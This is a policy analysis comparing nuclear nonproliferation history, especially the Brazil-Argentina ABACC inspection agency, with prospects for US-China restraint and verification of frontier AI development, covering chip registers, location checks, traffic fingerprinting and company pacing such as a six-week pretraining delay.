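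In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even a huge lead in AI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI would hurt either country but would not leave it defenseless, so each has more room for restraint than it would if AI could bring a decisive victory.

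### Profit and private companies

Nuclear weapons earn no revenue, whereas AI already does, and its developers expect it to earn far more. Karpf (2026) noted in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Grace's examples show that people sometimes slow down profitable technologies too, but few of those technologies have a potential market anywhere near that large.

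The nuclear cases offer little evidence that AI rivals could hold back, because states that renounced the bomb could keep the profitable part of the technology. Sweden kept its power reactors, Brazil kept its enrichment plants, and Argentina went on selling nuclear equipment abroad. An AI company, by contrast, often earns its money from the same models that people are worried about.

The nearest AI equivalent to keeping reactors while giving up bombs is Anthony Aguirre's proposal that developers build "tool AI" and avoid systems that are at once general, autonomous and highly capable. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes.

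Private ownership also means that a government cannot simply cancel the work, the way de Klerk cancelled South Africa's nuclear weapons program, but it can regulate it. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could approve or block new models in the same way. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about rules within one country, though he is more pessimistic about international restraint.

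Companies can do less by themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) sets out three steps toward slower development. A company can admit outside evaluators on its own, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. Agreements among companies in democracies would need government support because some raise legal problems, and governments would have to handle coordination with authoritarian states. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

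In South Africa, scientists and engineers pushed the bomb program forward. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down. Their support could make restraint easier, although they asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

### A lead that might last

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A lead in AI might last longer, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so a small lead could grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that such a lead could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. They doubt such an advantage is technically possible, but do not rule it out.

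The nuclear comparison is weakest on the consequences of waiting. Sweden could put off its decision for a decade because a bomb built in 1970 would have deterred an invader about as well as one built in 1960. Hedging suited Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil and Argentina because a state that waited could still change its mind. If leads in AI grow, a country that waits might never be able to catch up with its rival.

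So far, leads in AI have been short. McGuire puts China eight months behind the United States. But governments act on what they expect. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough is a fantasy.

### Reassuring China or pressing it

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a preventive attack less likely. They define restraint as not using AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The United States could still develop AI. It could commit to restraint by making public promises that would harm it if broken, or by making it difficult or impossible for itself to attack.

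Promises are weak because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same ones and break them once it was strong enough, and a sincere government might lose the next election to one that wouldn't keep them. Patell and Guest think reassurance would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and would use it. They are more hopeful if China doubts either point, because a modest increase in its confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack.

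The nuclear record supports Patell and Guest's caution about promises. South Africa destroyed its bombs, and Brazil and Argentina opened their nuclear plants to inspection. Under Patell and Guest's proposal, the United States would keep a dangerous capability and promise not to misuse it, which is closer to the assurances that Russia gave Ukraine and later broke. Steps that physically prevent an attack would be more convincing, but some of the most promising steps depend on technology that does not yet exist.

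McGuire wants to put pressure on China instead. Before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing in 2026, he argued that China would not accept serious limits on AI while it believed it could catch up. He recommended tighter export controls, which he thought could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. In his view, if China then saw American AI as a profound threat, it would have a reason to negotiate limits on both sides. He rejected both loosening the controls and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis.

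The South American cases count against this plan. Argentina responded to the American export law of 1978 by secretly starting to enrich uranium. Brazil turned down mutual inspections while it was behind and became more willing once it had caught up, which is the opposite of what McGuire expects from China. American pressure helped stop West Germany and Taiwan, but both relied on the United States for their defense.

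The two policies also work against each other. Patell and Guest want China to feel less threatened by American AI, while McGuire's plan depends on China feeling more threatened. The United States could try to extend its lead while reassuring China, but the harder it pushes to extend that lead, the less convincing the reassurance will be.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision, that existing models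 stay on sale, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because, he says, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Its effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason for the small effect is probably that Anthropic's other research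 continues in the meantime.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, so it has reason to stress how little a six-week delay achieves. But its model suggests that some voluntary measures would have an effect. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland estimated that it would delay earlier milestones by two to four weeks if developers kept up the practice as progress accelerated.

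The training delay is nonetheless a real example of a company accepting a disadvantage without waiting for its rivals, and in that respect it resembles Sweden's decision. But Sweden gave up a weapon, while Anthropic still plans to train its model in January. Carlsmith would call this "burning a lead", or slowing down while still ahead rather than dropping out of the race. It shows that a company can give up some of its lead for safety, but not that it would let a competitor overtake it.

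A leading developer can also gain only limited time by holding back. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, but by his figures Anthropic could gain at most a year by using up its entire lead over Chinese developers.

The delay could encourage restraint in others. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's responsible practices attract talented staff and push competitors to copy those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic also encourages others to race. Both effects are plausible, and a few days is too short to tell which will be stronger.

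Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Argentina took a similar risk in 1987 when it showed Brazil's president its secret enrichment plant, and Brazil opened its own plant nine months later. But Argentina could keep its plant running while it waited, whereas a country that paused AI development would lose some of its lead.

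## What a two-country inspection body could check in AI

If the United States and China agreed to hold back on AI, each would want to know whether the other was keeping its word. ABACC lets Brazil and Argentina check this about each other by counting nuclear material. People who design verification for AI have mostly used the IAEA and the American-Soviet arms treaties as models, so the comparison with ABACC is an inference from their work.

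The most complete draft of an American-Chinese agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs above 10²². Training for some 2025 models had already exceeded the upper limit, so the agreement would halt the most advanced work, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not exist.

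### ABACC's parts and their nearest equivalents

AI chips are the obvious thing to count. Like fissile material, they are hard to make and have many peaceful uses. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compares accounting for chips with accounting for uranium and notes that far fewer companies make high-end chips than process uranium. Inspectors can also count chips individually and check whether a server is in its rack, whereas the inspectors in South Africa struggled with badly measured waste.

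The MIRI draft gives each country 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia data-center chip it uses as a unit of measurement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register lists each cluster's location, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and each government must update it at least every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip stays on the register until inspectors certify its destruction. The 16-H100 threshold works much like the IAEA's significant quantity in setting the smallest amount that concerns inspectors.

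The draft also requires an American and a Chinese inspector stationed at the data center to approve in writing any training run between the two thresholds before it starts. This goes well beyond ABACC, whose inspectors check a plant's past activity but do not license future work. ABACC also borrows its inspectors from the industry they inspect. An AI version would send engineers from American AI companies into Chinese data centers and Chinese engineers into American ones. These engineers would be hard to fool, but their hosts would have good reason to keep out people who work for rival companies.

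Cameras carry over easily to AI, and the draft includes tamper-proof ones. Inspectors could probably also seal many servers without having to reopen them often, even though data-center staff need to reach their machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced only about 0.45 percent of them a year, though other parts fail too.

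ABACC has no laboratories of its own and sends uranium samples to existing ones in both countries. In AI, the sample would be a record of a computation, and the laboratory would be a group of computers that both sides trust. These computers would rerun the recorded work and check that the result matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a facility will exist but does not compare it with the laboratories ABACC uses. The facility would be harder to set up than those laboratories, because each government would fear that the other could read the records it submitted.

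The last part is the joint body. In the MIRI draft, a council initially made up of the United States and China sets policy by consensus, and a technical body under a director-general coordinates inspections. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's staff could look into missing servers first, as ABACC's secretariat does with missing uranium. But the draft also encourages both governments to verify compliance separately, so either could easily accuse the other without going through the joint staff.

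| Part of ABACC | Nearest equivalent in AI | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Counts fissile material and other uranium | Count AI chips | Baker |
| Governments declare stocks and movements | Chip register, updated every 90 days | Inferred from Scher and colleagues |
| Inspectors from the other country | American and Chinese inspectors in data centers | Inferred from Scher and colleagues |
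| Seals and cameras | Sealed servers, tamper-proof cameras | Seals inferred, cameras in Scher and colleagues |
| Existing laboratories in both countries | Jointly trusted computers that rerun recorded work | Inferred from Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secretariat that absorbs disputes | Joint technical body | Inferred from Scher and colleagues |

ABACC is also supported by the IAEA's separate inspections, which a purely American-Chinese body would lack. Without such inspections, other governments might well suspect the two leading AI powers of agreeing to overlook each other's violations. The MIRI draft would let more countries join the council, but it leaves the choice to later negotiation.

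### Checking a list of servers

Inspectors could test a register of servers the way ABACC tests a store of uranium. In the procedure Baker describes, inspectors pick serial numbers at random, and the operator has to show them those chips. Suppose a company declares 10,000 servers and 100 of the entries are false, because the server is missing or holds different chips. The formula that ABACC's inspectors can use for containers shows that about 295 checks, or 3 percent of the servers, would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed rises steeply when fewer entries are false.

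| False entries among 10,000 servers | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 295 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 3 | about 6,300 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The MIRI draft requires an owner to declare a cluster as small as three servers in one building with eight H100s each. To be confident of noticing that a single cluster of that size was missing, inspectors would have to check nearly two-thirds of the declared servers.

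Inspectors would also need to make sure the equipment they are shown is genuine. A 2026 US indictment alleged that smugglers had passed off dummy servers as real during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, and they suggest using a secret key built into a chip to verify its identity.

Inspectors who sample servers from a list cannot find a server that is missing from it. Inspections in Brazil and Argentina have the same gap, since neither country has an Additional Protocol. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focus most on chips already under control. Finding hidden chips gets less attention, although it is the first task to become impossible as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

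Satellites can reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones begin to look like ordinary buildings. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of all the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large buildings.

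A joint body would therefore need help from intelligence agencies. According to Baker, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites in four countries, and in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it acted mainly or entirely on tips from such agencies. The United States and China would have to decide how much of their intelligence on each other to share with a staff that was half foreign.

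The search for hidden chips would get easier over time if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. Hidden stocks could not grow, and AI chips are typically useful for only a few years. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to monitor or even stop production.

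### Why use is harder to check than ownership

ABACC can learn a lot about how a country has used its uranium by measuring it. If all the uranium is still there and still at 4 percent enrichment, none of it has gone into a bomb. But a chip looks the same after training a forbidden model as it did before. Baker adds that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium release tiny particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and that AI has no obvious counterpart.

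Some evidence of AI training can be detected from outside the building while the chips are running. Training a large model uses a great deal of electricity over a long period. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and other heavy computing do too, and that no one has published a study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that analyzes network traffic and chip activity also recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade detection.

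Inspectors would also have very little time. According to the MIRI draft, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. On the same assumptions, a data center with 100,000 of them would pass it in less than three hours. A yearly inventory, which suits stored uranium, would confirm that every chip was in its place but not show whether the chips had been used to pass the limit.

Even an accurate measurement of computing would gradually become less informative as algorithms improved. In a little over four years, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 10²² operations would achieve what 10²⁴ do now. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

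The draft responds by restricting research into better algorithms and letting the technical body lower the limits. Its drafters dislike banning research but think an agreement limited to chips would soon fail. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it compute for longer on each question, and a limit on training would not cover that.

### How ready the methods are

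Two papers from 2026 rate many of the same methods. Ansari sorts 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that could be in place within about a year to enforce American export controls.

| Method | Ansari | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Established, high effectiveness, invasive |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software | Novel, high effectiveness, not invasive |
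| Fixed cameras with remote inspection | Not rated separately | Relatively established, medium effectiveness |
| Meter inside the chip | Needs research and development | Not rated |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research and development | Not rated |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | Not rated |

A location check sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. Nvidia is developing a version of this for its own chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to send the messages. The method cannot locate a chip while it is switched off or in transit, and a determined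 owner could try to distort the timing.

These ratings would probably be lower in an agreement between rivals. An American exporter can require location checks as a condition of sale, but the United States cannot impose that condition on the AI chips China makes itself. China would also hesitate to rely on timing servers run by an American company, so the two countries would have to run the network together.

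Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough to be useful. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make it harder to require a meter in every chip. Ansari does not think the hardware has to be tamper-proof. It may be enough that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with IAEA seals.

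In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. A database of public information about AI development rates high for feasibility, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies rates medium. An itemized inventory of a data center's hardware rates low, although it is the closest of the three to ABACC's everyday work.

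The rating is low because no organization has the authority to demand such an inventory, not because the hardware is hard to count. Brazil and Argentina had no such organization either until 1991, when they created one for their own territory without waiting for a worldwide agreement. A two-country body for the United States and China could likewise be quicker to set up than a global agency, because only two governments would have to agree.

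### Monitoring the traffic of a data center

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check what chips have been doing without putting a meter inside them. A device on every cable between a data center and the outside world computes a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The company keeps the data, and inspectors receive only the fingerprints, from which nobody can reconstruct it.

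Later the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random. The company sends the matching data to the jointly trusted computers, which check that the data fits the fingerprint and that the declared work produces that data. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Even a tenth of a percent may be too much. If the records corresponded evenly to computing time, it would amount to almost nine hours a year, enough for a data center with 100,000 H100s to do about three times as much computation as the MIRI draft's limit. Inspectors would need about 9,400 checks a year to have a 95 percent chance of catching a single run at the limit. That seems manageable if computers do the checking.

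The design's most useful feature for two rivals is that neither has to trust a processor made by the other. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the company a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the company can confirm that they receive only fingerprints. This resembles ABACC's practice of letting both sides see the same measurement.

The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the work itself. It depends on guards or cameras to make sure there is no other way out. Exact reruns are also difficult, because AI computations can give slightly different results each time. The device is only a design for now, though a small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration version in a few months.

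### Verifying limits on research

Research is the hardest activity to monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the size of the smallest cluster that would have to be registered under the MIRI draft, and no known method could find all clusters that small.

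Inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems. He lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors stationed inside AI companies. Some of these measures are not ready to use, and some may prove undesirable. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense.

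Nuclear inspectors would recognize several of these measures, including interviews with researchers. But the South Africans who spoke freely to inspectors were describing a program their government had already ended and disclosed. A researcher in a secret national project would risk prison by talking. As AI systems do more of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because people and investors tend to obey the law. This estimate fits private companies better than a government that has decided to cheat, which is the more serious worry in the American-Chinese case.

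### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. A country needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The conflict is worst when satellite images show too little and when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

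Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the kind of technology matters. Missile silos are large, fixed in place and have no civilian purpose, so a rival can count them from space. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Uranium enrichment is also dual-use, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched the uranium. A data center is as easy to see as a silo, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's, because the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

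In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, builds on both arguments. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Even this could set off a vicious circle. China might fear that the monitoring data showed how quickly it could mobilize its computers, and share less. The United States would be less sure that China was complying. Better AI analysis could restore some of that certainty, but it would also let American analysts infer more about China from the same data, including data they had stored for years. China would then share even less, while opponents of the agreement in Washington would use any remaining doubt to demand more access. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

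His historical example is the nuclear test ban. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a calculation of what instruments could detect. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

One reply is that engineers can separate the evidence of compliance from the secret. Brazil did this at Resende by covering centrifuge parts that inspectors did not need to see, and the fingerprinting device is an attempt to do the same for AI. Daley wants any agreement to require this separation and to test how much secret information each method leaks, but calls it conjecture that it would work against a determined state. In AI, the amount of computing a country uses is both what inspectors need to verify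 and a strategic secret, so the evidence and the secret are harder to separate than they were at Resende.

Baker, writing three years earlier, gives another reply, which is that governments have accepted very uncomfortable disclosures before. Nearly every country tells inspectors where its nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The strongest inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The two countries inspected each other's medium-range missiles, for example, before they allowed inspections of the long-range missiles that mattered more. If experience with a limited system calms fears about spying, it could make governments more willing to accept a stronger one.

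Daley's own evidence partly supports this. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Better monitoring made the agreement easier to write but did not settle the politics, since the treaty has still not entered into force. The danger Daley describes is real, but it seems greatest when one side improves its monitoring in secret. Both sides should be less afraid of methods they have tested together.

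Monitoring cannot make a country want restraint. Daley notes that a country that expects a small lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The American and Chinese presidents met in May, September and November 2026. Axios reported that after the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. In Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

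US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

None of these announcements provides for verification. The promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check, because inspectors would have nothing to count. A chip register would not show whether an officer really considered a target or simply approved what the software suggested.

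The United States and China are perhaps where Brazil and Argentina were in 1986, when they agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents, five years before they created ABACC. But Brazil and Argentina had by then settled their worst quarrel, over the Itaipu dam. The worst quarrel between the United States and China, over Taiwan, is unresolved. Because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, any system that tracked chips from the factory would become part of that dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan, although outside the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement that also includes the United States. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chipmaking, which it cares about far more than Taiwan's nuclear industry.

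### Verified limits or technical exchange

Supporters of verified limits think there is no time for a slow approach. Scher and colleagues argue that with each year of delay, more chips spread around the world and small clusters become more dangerous. They also want to stop before anyone trains a system that could do great harm, because after that an agreement would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

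The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, has published an argument for a technical exchange between the two countries, which would be a more modest step. Neither government would have to open a data center or give up a lead. An exchange also suits the present state of the talks, since a dialogue and an incident channel already give experts a reason to meet. But it would not limit what either country builds, so both could exchange safety papers for years while their companies trained ever more capable systems.

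Every proposal to start with inspections failed in Brazil and Argentina, which favors starting with exchange. But eleven years passed between their first cooperation agreement and the creation of ABACC, their joint inspection agency, and for much of that time neither country was close to a bomb.

The two approaches conflict less than their supporters suggest. A staged version of the MIRI draft begins with confidence-building and transparency, and Daley wants joint tests of monitoring methods to start before negotiating positions harden and to run in much shorter cycles than the nuclear scientists had. American and Chinese engineers could, for instance, build the fingerprinting device together and attack it on a test cluster that holds no secrets. They would learn what it can detect and what information it reveals, without either government first having to promise anything about its own data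 centers.
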